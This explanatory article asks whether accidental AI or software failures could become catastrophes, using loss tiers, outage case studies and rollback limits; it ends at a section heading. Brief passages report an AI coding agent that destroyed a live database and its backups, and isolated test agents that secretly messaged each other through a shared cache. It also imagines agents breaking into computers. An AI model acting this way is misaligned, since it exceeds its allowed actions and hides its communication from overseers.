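# Whether an accidental AI engineering failure could reach catastrophic scale

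## What counts as an accidental AI failure, and what counts as a catastrophe?

An accidental AI failure is a breakdown that no person intended and in which artificial intelligence (AI) plays some part. Ordinary software faults have already grounded airlines and frozen hospital computers in many countries at once, and engineers usually had most of the machines running again within days. Companies now let AI systems write and operate some of their software, so the old engineering question of how bad the worst accident could be now applies to AI as well.

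Whether an accidental AI failure could reach catastrophic scale depends on the largest loss that a given class of failure could plausibly cause. Globaia's *Already Happening*, a collection of real-world cases, puts the incident monitor of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries) at over 14,000 entries. That count does not answer the question, because many small incidents are compatible with almost any guess about the biggest one.

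There are roughly three views. Some people think the damage from accidents is limited, because engineers find the bug, undo it and restore service before losses grow very large. Others think accidents can be catastrophic, because some systems, especially power grids, are hard to restart and many sectors can fail together. A third group thinks attacks are the larger danger, because an attacker can choose the worst target and moment and then obstruct the repair.

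### Accident and attack

An accident is a harmful failure that no one intended, while an attack is harm that a person or group sets out to cause. The same technical fault can count as either, depending on what people intended.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a hypothetical example. A large electricity company uses software to decide, minute by minute, which of its power stations should run. A machine learning model trained on years of market data forecasts prices and profits, and when the forecast profit drops below zero, the software shuts stations down without asking anyone. During routine debugging, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally releases simulated data into a public feed that the software reads. The data show a massive oversupply of electricity. In the few seconds it would take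 to correct the mistake, the software shuts down several major plants and the region loses power.

The blackout is an accident because nobody intended it. If a saboteur wrote the same false numbers into the same feed, the model, the shutdown command and the blackout would be unchanged, but the event would be an attack. Arnold and Toner make this connection when they warn that bad actors may exploit this sensitivity to data. An attack could do more harm, because the engineer's mistake comes at a random moment and ends when somebody notices it, while a saboteur could wait for the coldest night of the year and keep the false data flowing.

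Some cases are hard to classify. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a command line or a company's software) may break into another firm's computers to complete a task, even though the people who set the task never wanted a break-in. This looks like an attack to the victim, but it is an accident if no person intended it.

Another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios is harder to classify. A missile defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. The false alarm is accidental, but the strike is deliberate. The danger is serious, but the scenario is little evidence of how far a software failure can grow without anyone choosing to escalate it.

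### Four ways AI can be involved

AI can contribute to an accident in different ways, and people who argue about "AI failures" often have only one in mind.

1. It wrote the faulty code. A model produces a program or an update, people install it, and it breaks something. By then the AI may be nowhere near the system, and the failure looks like any other bug.
2. It acted as an agent on live systems, and deleted, changed or switched off something that people depended on.
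3. It sat in a control loop, where it read measurements and steered physical equipment on the strength of them. The electricity company's software is of this kind. So is the controller in Arnold and Toner's imagined chemical plant, which goes on reading "safe" after a windstorm has disrupted the sensors, so that the operators leave the exhaust vents open while the plant makes chlorine gas.
4. It changed how fast other people alter their systems. The AI need not make any mistake of its own here. If engineers release ten updates where they used to release one, and the share of bad updates stays the same, they release ten times as many bad ones.

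Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that if people and models err at the same rate, a faster model produces more errors in less time. This argument assumes equal error rates, and it is about the number of failures, not the size of the largest.

### How large is a catastrophe?

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that disrupts the normal life of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". It may be sudden and local, or widespread and long-lasting. Perset and Aranda adapted this draft wording from the United Nations and Red Cross definitions of a disaster. The definition contains no figures and, like those definitions, depends on the affected community's capacity to cope, so an event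 that overwhelms a small town could qualify where a much costlier one in a rich capital would not. It also does not distinguish accidents from attacks, because the underlying definition of an incident includes malfunctions and both intentional and unintentional misuse.

The requirement that a disruption be irreversible matters a good deal for software. Every AI disaster must first be a "serious AI incident", which for critical infrastructure means a "serious and irreversible disruption". A blackout that ends the next morning would probably fail that test, although deaths during the blackout would qualify it under another heading. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a shorter account of the same definitions, also lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm.

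Numerical thresholds for catastrophe come from American state law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires disclosure and reporting from developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two harms. Either more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or property worth over 1 billion dollars is damaged or lost. Either harm must arise from a single incident.

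New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now has the same thresholds. The original version's thresholds were 100 or more people or at least 1 billion dollars, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Would either law cover an ordinary bug? On the wording, hardly ever. The deaths or the damage are only half of the definition. The model must also have done one of three things:

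- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a frontier model writes a faulty update that stops the computers of a thousand hospitals, and sixty patients die. The number of deaths is high enough, but the event falls outside the definition because the model did not help with a weapon, do anything resembling a crime or escape anyone's control. The electricity company's software would be excluded even earlier, because a forecasting model for one industry is not a general-purpose model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill behind the amended act, has the same three triggers.

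Both laws might still cover some accidental failures through one other requirement. Developers must report a "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. Neither law defines "loss of control", but it presumably includes an agent that ignored a command to stop and injured someone, and not a bad line of code. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers that a malfunction does not automatically qualify as a reportable incident.

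The money threshold also has a gap, because both laws count damage to tangible and intangible property and exclude falls in share value, but do not mention lost income. In an outage, people mostly lose sales, wages and time. A failure could therefore cost an economy several billion dollars and still fall below the threshold on a narrow reading of "property".

California's lawmakers did have accidents in mind, since their opening findings list both malfunctions and malicious uses as sources of catastrophic risk. An AI that breaks into computers without anyone ordering it to is an accident in the sense that nobody intended it, even though its conduct would count as a cyberattack under the statute. The statute therefore covers AI that misbehaves, but it mostly leaves out AI that is simply wrong.

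The state thresholds are still useful as the bottom tier of a three-tier scale. The top tier comes from the literature on global risks, where Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses as a mark of global catastrophe. The middle tier is only a working label, because there is no settled line between the other two. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria exist even for deciding when an AI incident can no longer be handled nationally.

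| Tier | Deaths | Loss | Origin of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disaster | about 50 to 100 | 1 billion dollars | SB 53 and the two versions of the RAISE Act |
| National catastrophe | thousands or more, in one country | more than 100 billion dollars, in one country | working label |
| Global catastrophe | about 10 million | 10 trillion dollars | Bostrom and Ćirković |

Each tier's financial threshold is a hundred times the one below it, but the gap in deaths between the top two tiers is much larger. Showing that an accident could kill a hundred people meets the threshold in the state laws, but it provides very little evidence that an accident could kill ten million.

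### What makes a loss large

A simple accounting identity helps to locate the disagreement:

L = N × c × T + D

L is the total loss, N the number of people or firms affected, c the cost per hour to each of them, T the number of hours until recovery, and D the permanent damage, such as wrecked machines or unrecoverable data.

Suppose a fault stops one million firms, costs each 100 dollars an hour, and causes no permanent damage. After ten hours the loss is 1 billion dollars, the first tier. At the same rate, a loss of 100 billion would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A loss of 10 trillion would take more than eleven years, so an accident on that scale would also need more victims or a higher hourly cost. World output puts a rough limit on both. The world economy produces somewhat over 100 trillion dollars a year, or around 12 billion an hour, so even a complete worldwide standstill would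 take about five weeks to cost 10 trillion in lost output. Anyone who expects an accident to reach the top tier has to explain either a nearly total stoppage that lasts for weeks or an enormous amount of permanent damage.

The identity also works for deaths if c is the number of extra deaths per affected person per hour and D is the number of deaths the fault causes at once. An outage that affects a billion people would have to kill one in a hundred of them to reach 10 million deaths.

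The short formula hides two complications. Recovery times differ from victim to victim, and the hourly cost seldom stays constant. A hospital with a working generator loses little on the first day of a blackout and a great deal once the fuel runs out. A stricter version adds up the victims one by one and lets each one's hourly cost vary with time:

L = Σᵢ ∫₀^Tᵢ cᵢ(t) dt + D

If the hourly cost c rises as an outage continues, multiplying the hourly cost of a short outage by a longer duration T will underestimate the loss.

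Hardly anyone disputes that an accident can make N large, because millions of machines run the same software and one update reaches them all. People disagree about whether an accident can make T or D large at the same time. Arnold and Toner's fictional scenarios show how one term can be large while another is small. In one, a chip factory's optimisation software overheats six lithography machines worth over 100 million dollars each, so D exceeds 600 million dollars, but N is a single company. In another, a maker of driverless taxis sends out an update that makes the cars brake for human faces, and they begin to stop short beside city buses that carry a singer's portrait, causing thousands of collisions across the country. N is large, but the company could presumably stop the collisions by withdrawing the update.

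Their heat-wave scenario comes closer to being both an accidental failure and a catastrophe. The second version of the electricity company's software runs the turbines to profit from high prices for weeks, without accounting for wear. Dozens of turbines fail, starting another wave of blackouts that affects many customers, and a software update can't repair the damage. The scenario is fictional and doesn't show how likely such an event is.

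### How one fault becomes many

A fault can reach a large N in two ways. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a faulty component, setting or assumption. The driverless taxis are an example. No car's failure causes another's, since each would have braked for the portrait even if it had been the only one on the road. In a cascading failure, each lost part overloads or disables the next. For example, when some power stations drop out, the rest have to carry their load, and if they cannot, they drop out too.

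The two routes need different repairs. After a common-mode failure, one correction may fix every copy, provided that engineers can still deliver it to the machines. After a cascade, removing the original fault does not restore the parts that have already failed, and operators may have to restart them in a particular order. The two routes can also combine. In the heat wave, one flawed rule wears out dozens of turbines in a common-mode failure, and their loss then destabilises the grid and begins a cascade.

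The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are to be expected in some systems. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which, by Bianchi and colleagues' account, had no single cause that was easy to find. Several trivial faults and human errors, each harmless by itself, combined to get past the safety measures. Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Operators can follow the interactions in a linear system, while the parts of a complex system affect one another in unexpected ways. A loosely coupled system has slack or a substitute when a part fails, while in a tightly coupled system the failure directly affects other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over a sick professor's lectures. Rail transport is tightly coupled but mostly linear. A nuclear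 plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because some combination of small faults will eventually get past the safety measures, given enough years of operation.

Bianchi and colleagues think that AI is becoming both complex and tightly coupled. They call deep neural networks complex because nobody can predict how one will respond to a new input. They were more cautious about coupling, writing in 2023 that few systems fed one model's output into another. That judgement is now out of date. In an OpenAI test that Globaia describes, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to run in isolation used a shared software cache to exchange messages.

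Perrow's argument supports those who expect accidents to keep happening, but it is much less useful for judging how severe they could be. The theory predicts accidents given "long enough" but sets no date, so a decade without one cannot refute it. Complexity and coupling also do not determine the size of the loss, which depends on what the system controls. A complex, tightly coupled booking system may fail as often as a similarly complex and coupled reactor but do far less harm. Bianchi and colleagues saw no fatal risks from AI "any time soon", but they recommended keeping the coupling loose, for instance by making a car that takes spoken instructions ask for confirmation before it acts. That pause matters little in a car park, but in a system that reprices electricity every minute, it would remove much of the speed for which the company bought the software.

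## How large have the worst accidental software failures been?

No known software accident, except possibly a blackout, has killed thousands of people in one country or cost it 100 billion dollars. The largest outages have cost billions of dollars, and officials have linked them to very few deaths. Two of the costliest happened in July 2024 and November 2026. The day after the second began, a network fault stopped air traffic across the United States.

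### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software monitors customers' computers for intruders. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer rather than just one program.

The company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program, which customers could delay, and it sent out small content files describing new patterns of attack, which reached all connected machines at about the same time. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty content file.

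CrowdStrike's root cause analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between a family of detection rules, which had 21 input fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked up a 21st value and the mismatch did no harm. The new file contained a rule that tested the last field, so Falcon read memory past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows. The tool that checked content files before release missed the problem because its programmers had assumed the program would supply 21 values.

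CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This spared the machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in a restricted mode and delete the file, often in person and often after having to find a disk-encryption key. Tech Report's *Microsoft’s Global Outage Hit 8.5 Million Devices* quotes Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again ten days later.

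The best-known estimate of the damage is 5.4 billion dollars, from Parametrix, a firm that models cloud outages for insurers. It covers only the direct financial losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. It leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and nearly all foreign companies, so the worldwide loss must have been higher, though any figure for it is a guess. Tech Report cites insurance experts who put it in the tens of billions, but gives no method. *Microsoft IT outage could cost over $1 billion* (Nam, 2024) reports that Patrick Anderson, whose consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimates the cost of strikes and stoppages, put the loss at well over 1 billion dollars within days of the outage. He compared it with the hacking of a company that supplies software to American car dealers, which had cost about 1 billion dollars and affected fewer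 people.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, measured the effect on hospitals in a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*. They had been scanning the internet-facing services of 2,232 American hospitals, and 759 (34%) lost at least one service during the outage. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were patient-facing, such as access to health records. Most came back within six hours. The scan could not measure what happened inside the hospitals or to any patient, so it could not have detected a death. CrowdStrike disputed the results, partly because the researchers had not checked that the affected networks ran its software.

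### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a subscription service that includes Outlook mail, the Teams meeting app and the AI assistant Copilot. Users reach it through gateway servers, which accept each connection and pass it to the right service.

In July 2026 Microsoft released a fix for these servers that contained a defect. Under certain loads, many tasks on a server queued for the same internal resource, a condition called lock contention, until the server stopped responding. The defect did the most harm on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

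Two changes then triggered the defect. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routine automatic failover moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason, which would have been harmless by itself. About 15 hours after the failover, during the American traffic peak, servers began to freeze, and the traffic system sent their users to the servers that still worked.

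The outage spread because the remaining servers had to carry the traffic of those that froze. If total traffic stays the same and a fraction f of the servers is out, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its normal load. That is 1.16 times the normal load with 14% out, twice with half out, and five times with 80% out. Each server that froze made the next more likely to freeze, so the outage was both a common-mode failure and a cascade.

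More than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final report, applies the 80% to North America only. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault kept them from working.

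By 19:20 UTC engineers had worked out that missing servers, not extra traffic, had caused the overload. They needed another twelve hours to reverse the faulty change on even part of the gateway, because their usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change from July and waiting traffic overloaded the restarted servers. They eventually wrote an update that restored the old code and applied it to large groups of servers, restarting each server twice. Microsoft put the main disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and declared the incident resolved about twelve hours after that.

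In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' surgeries and community services. Some operations did not go ahead, and staff had trouble with urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. IBTimes Australia reports no deaths, but harm from a late referral could take months to appear and would be very hard to trace to a single day's delay.

There was almost no permanent damage. Microsoft said it eventually delivered all the queued business mail. Some messages to consumer mailboxes idle for more than 30 days expired, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma*.

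Anderson's firm put the lost productivity at about 7 billion dollars, an estimate Anderson called a starting point. Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft* reports his assumption that most of the 430 million users were only inconvenienced, but that up to 26 million on Thursday and 51 million on Friday lost enough work to cost somebody money. The estimate works out to roughly 90 dollars per affected person per day.

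Insurers expected to pay far less. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026) reports that the rating firm Morningstar DBRS forecast insured losses of 300 to 500 million dollars. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, thought the total might stay below 100 million, while its competitor Kovrr thought it could reach 700 million, according to Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365*. Insurance leaves out much of the real loss because some policies cover only malicious attacks, many pay nothing for the first four to twelve hours, and a firm has to prove that it lost sales rather than just postponing them.

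Estimates differ on which outage was worse. Anderson's estimate of $7 billion for the Microsoft outage is several times his first estimate for CrowdStrike, but CyberCube ranks CrowdStrike as worse, with insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both rankings could be right, because a mail outage wastes a few hours for many people, whereas a check-in failure stops sales that a company can document.

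### The American ground stop, November 2026

On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. It had done this only twice in the previous 25 years.

L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. One of its technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, then tried again on 13 November. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a fault in the fibre line, unknown to the technician, kept the router from configuring itself. The technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

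The work in Arkansas also appeared to set off trouble at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that older parts of the network became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, the regional facilities that direct aircraft at high altitude. The disruption affected both the primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). L3Harris blocked the two sites, the FAA switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, and flights resumed at 8:15 that evening, less than five hours after the trouble began.

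About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA halted takeoffs. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* notes that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout. Controllers landed the aircraft safely. The FAA accepted thousands of cancellations to lower the risk of collision. A complete loss of radio contact would have been much more dangerous.

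The three parties, who all have contracts, budgets or reputations to protect, still disagree about the cause. Bedford, in a preliminary analysis, blames bad installation and configuration. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper division made the new routers, says "They did not fail" in a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026).

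Counts of the cancelled flights vary by source. The FAA counted about 12,462 for the Friday, while the tracking site FlightAware counted 9,132. Most of the gap probably comes from which airlines' flights each included, since major airlines accounted for 9,082 of the FAA's total. Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US* explains that the analytics company Cirium used a broader measure, which included flights that had not left within three hours of schedule. Counts also rose as the day went on. Saturday's cancellations stood at just over 4,000 in Berger and Rose (2026), *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, and had passed 6,150 in a later report by NDTV Profit (2026). The FAA also warned that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation on its list.

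Many people suspected AI in both November failures. The FAA had recently begun to introduce SMART, an AI tool that helps identify problems and reroute planes. SMART's maker denied any connection. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) quotes Bedford as saying on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Microsoft described its outage as a technical issue unrelated to cyberattacks or AI. Both organisations were assessing their own failures and had not finished investigating. Their later findings are consistent with the denials, although outsiders cannot check how Microsoft's programmers wrote the July fix.

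### Failures that cost less money or more lives

On 8 July 2022 engineers at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, removed a filter from some of its routers during an upgrade. Routing data flooded the core of the network and shut it down. The engineers managed the network through the network itself, so they lost much of their access to it. More than 12 million customers lost service for about 26 hours, card payments failed across Canada, and many people could not call emergency services. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated the cost to the Canadian economy at about 142 million Canadian dollars.

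A much smaller failure at Optus, an Australian telephone company, had worse consequences. In September 2025 a firewall upgrade blocked several hundred emergency calls in multiple states over about 13 hours. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company was slow to notice. Officials at first linked as many as four deaths to the outage, but police later doubted the link in at least one case.

In October 2025 a timing error in software that manages internet addresses at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, cut off a database service in its Virginia region. Other services there depended on the database, and many websites and apps failed for up to 15 hours. CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million, according to Insurance Age's *CyberCube estimates $38m to $581m insurance loss from AWS outage*. In January 2023 contractors accidentally deleted files while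 synchronising the main and backup databases of the FAA's safety-notice system, according to The Hill's *FAA finds outage was unintentionally caused by contractors*. The resulting ground stop lasted about 90 minutes.

Software that steers a machine can kill far more people than these service failures did, even though it reaches far fewer. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control program pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. Nobody could have rolled back the software in the minutes before each crash. Regulators then grounded the model, for about 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost more than $20 billion.

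### An AI agent deletes a database

AI agents have also caused accidents, though much smaller ones. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online-course community DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a list of what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the list on the old one, so the agent created duplicates of resources he already had. While deleting the duplicates, it loaded an older list that included the live course platform, and then ran the command that destroys everything listed.

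The command deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about 24 hours later. In his published account, Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run such commands without proper review.

### The cases on the three tiers

| Failure | Cause | Reach | Duration | Estimated loss (US dollars unless stated) | Known deaths | Tier |
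|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Flight software acted on one faulty sensor | Two aircraft, then the whole fleet | Minutes; about 20 months' grounding in the US | Over 20 billion, to Boeing | 189 and 157 | Serious disaster |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Filter removed from routers | Over 12 million customers | About 26 hours | NetBlocks: 142 million Canadian dollars | None officially attributed | Below the first |
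| FAA notice system, January 2023 | Deleted files | Departures across the US | About 90 minutes | No firm estimate | None | Probably below the first |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty content file | 8.5 million Windows machines | Hours to about ten days | Parametrix: 5.4 billion, Fortune 500 only | None officially attributed | Serious disaster |
| Optus, September 2025 | Firewall upgrade | Several hundred emergency calls | About 13 hours | No firm estimate | Up to four | Below the first |
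| AWS, October 2025 | Timing error in address software | Many websites and apps | Up to 15 hours | CyberCube: 38 to 581 million, insured | None reported | Uncertain; insured loss below the first |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | AI agent deleted live systems | One organisation | About 24 hours | Small | None | Far below the first |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden gateway defect | Up to 51 million people with lost work in a day | About 24 hours | Anderson: 7 billion | None reported | Serious disaster |
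| FAA network, November 2026 | Router traffic flood | 17 of 22 en-route centres | Under five hours | No firm estimate | None | Uncertain, near the first |

The last row is uncertain because nobody seems to have published a careful estimate. Airlines cancelled roughly 15,000 flights on Friday and Saturday. At 100 passengers a flight, the loss would reach 1 billion dollars if each cancelled seat cost the passenger and airline about 650 dollars combined. That is possible, but the total would include flights cancelled for other reasons.

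None of these cases comes near the second tier. Anderson's 7 billion is 7 percent of the 100 billion dollars that marks a national catastrophe, and it was spread across more than 70 countries. At his rate of about 3.5 billion a day, the Microsoft outage would have had to last four weeks to cost 100 billion worldwide, and most companies would have found another way to send email long before then. Even if the CrowdStrike outage cost tens of billions, it would fall short of the threshold.

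The past 25 years without a software accident on the scale of a national catastrophe are some evidence that software accidents tend to stay small, but the record is short. If accidents on that scale happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). Over 25 years, that chance falls to 5% when λ is 0.12, or about one accident every eight years, so the record rules out only higher rates at the usual 95% level. The earlier years are also weaker evidence, because far fewer companies then depended on the same few cloud providers.

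Near misses would help answer this question, but companies rarely publish them. Microsoft's defect was on servers around the world for more than three months, and probably nobody outside the company would have heard of it if Teams had stayed on its own gateway. The failed installation in Arkansas on 21 October became public only because the second attempt stopped the country's flights. FedScoop reported that only 69 of the upgraded routers were in operation at that point, out of more than 3,600 that the FAA expects to convert. There is no way to tell how many similar faults engineers have caught in time, or how bad the worst of them would have been.

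The record contains less evidence about AI than about other software. Only the DataTalks.Club deletion involved an AI agent, and it hit one small organisation whose cloud provider happened to have a spare copy of the data. Companies have let agents work on live systems for only a few years, so even a fairly likely kind of large accident might not have happened yet.

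## Why do most software failures end within hours or days?

Most large software outages have ended within a day or two. People who doubt that a software accident could become a catastrophe attribute this to five conditions. Engineers can return faulty software to its last working version (rollback) and restore lost data from copies. The machines are usually undamaged, staff can work by hand in the meantime, and nobody is resisting the repair. If all five are true, an outage is short and leaves little permanent damage, so even a fault that reaches millions of machines does limited harm.

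### What past cyber catastrophes cost

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral candidate at the University of Kent, counted 21 cyber events since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least 800 million dollars each (*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, 2024). Together they cost 310.4 billion dollars. Natural disasters cost about 4.3 trillion dollars between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much.

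Johansmeyer explains the gap by reversibility, meaning how easily people can undo the damage. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine, and the power was back within about six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because the storm had destroyed over 22,000 poles, 26,000 spans of wire and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to reach and replace. Johansmeyer thinks the ease of reversing cyber damage "appears to have created an upper limit for economic effect".

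Johansmeyer's newer dataset, in *Rewriting History* (2026), has 24 events. Their listed losses add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, although a summary table in the same article comes to about $378 billion. The two most expensive were the email worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), at about $73 billion each. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for about 82% of the total, and no event since 2009 has reached the average loss of $14.8 billion.

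The CrowdStrike failure is the only accident among the 24 events. That arguably helps Johansmeyer's case, because people wrote most of the others to spread or do damage, and the victims still recovered. But he admits that his loss estimates are poor. He drew 93 of them from 20 sources, including several popular lists of the worst viruses in history, and for eight events he had only figures from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. He replies that exaggerated figures would only strengthen his conclusion. That is true for the old worms but not for CrowdStrike, because he chose an estimate of $1.7 billion over Parametrix's $5.4 billion, which covered only the largest American companies.

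His data are also in some tension with his conclusion. If SoBig really cost 73 billion dollars, one software event has already caused nearly three-quarters of the 100 billion dollars in losses that marks a national catastrophe, although its victims were spread over many countries. If the figure is far too high, the dataset contains much less information about large losses than it seems to. In either case, future losses could exceed the largest one in these 27 years.

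Johansmeyer has a professional stake in the question, since he brokers some cyber reinsurance. His slides for a January 2026 talk, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, describe his research as a study of how exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of cyber insurance. Others find a similar history more worrying. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, agrees that past events were "largely manageable" but thinks they reveal weaknesses that could produce a worse one. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, warns insurers that such disruptions could set off a chain reaction across the economy. Looking at how repair works and where it has gone wrong helps in choosing between these views.

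### Rolling the software back

A careful company keeps the previous version of its software ready to run and releases the new one in stages. It might install an update on 1% of its machines, compare their error rates with those of the rest, and widen the release only if nothing looks wrong. If a fault appears immediately, it affects only that 1%, and engineers switch those machines back to the previous version.

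Staged release is worse at catching rare faults. If an update gives each machine a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing per day, the chance that 1,000 test machines all run for a day without a crash is about 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the company would probably miss the fault. Missing it seldom matters much, since a million machines would then suffer only about a hundred crashes a day. The dangerous faults do nothing until some shared condition, such as a date or a surge in traffic, triggers them everywhere. Microsoft's faulty gateway fix ran for over three months before the load on its servers exposed it, and by then the usual rollback tools were of little use.

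Rollback can also make matters worse. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, installed new code in stages on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. On 1 August the setting that activated the new function also activated an obsolete one on the eighth server, which began to flood the market with orders. Engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the obsolete function on those too. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, most of it in about 45 minutes. Even a perfect rollback would have restored only the program and would not have undone the trades Knight had already made.

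Rollback also requires that engineers can reach the machines. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost that access. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

A second failure followed within moments. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that other computers use to find its services. Engineers had programmed these servers to withdraw their own addresses from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, which is sensible when one site has a bad connection. This time every site had lost contact, so all the servers withdrew their addresses and nobody could find them, even though they were still running.

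The engineers could not simply reverse the command, because their normal route into the data centres and the separate emergency network were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools relied on the address system that had just gone down. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also lost company email and that their digital badges stopped opening office doors. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where they lost more time because the company had made the buildings and the routers hard to tamper with.

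Restarting was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of all traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers brought services back gradually, as they had practised in "storm" drills that took whole regions offline, though they had never rehearsed the loss of the backbone itself. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Francois Richard, an engineer at the company (now called Meta), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022). Meta has since made the drills harsher, and its *Lights Out Systems On Validating Instant Power Loss Readiness* (2026) describes cutting the power to large working regions without any preparation.

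The premise held for Facebook because the company had a limited number of buildings and could send skilled people to them. After the CrowdStrike failure, someone often had to attend to each computer separately. At a quarter of an hour each, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of labour, or a 40-hour week from some 53,000 technicians. Large organisations employ many technicians and can repair their most important machines first, but the delay would be much longer for equipment in remote places or equipment that only a few specialists understand.

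### Restoring the data

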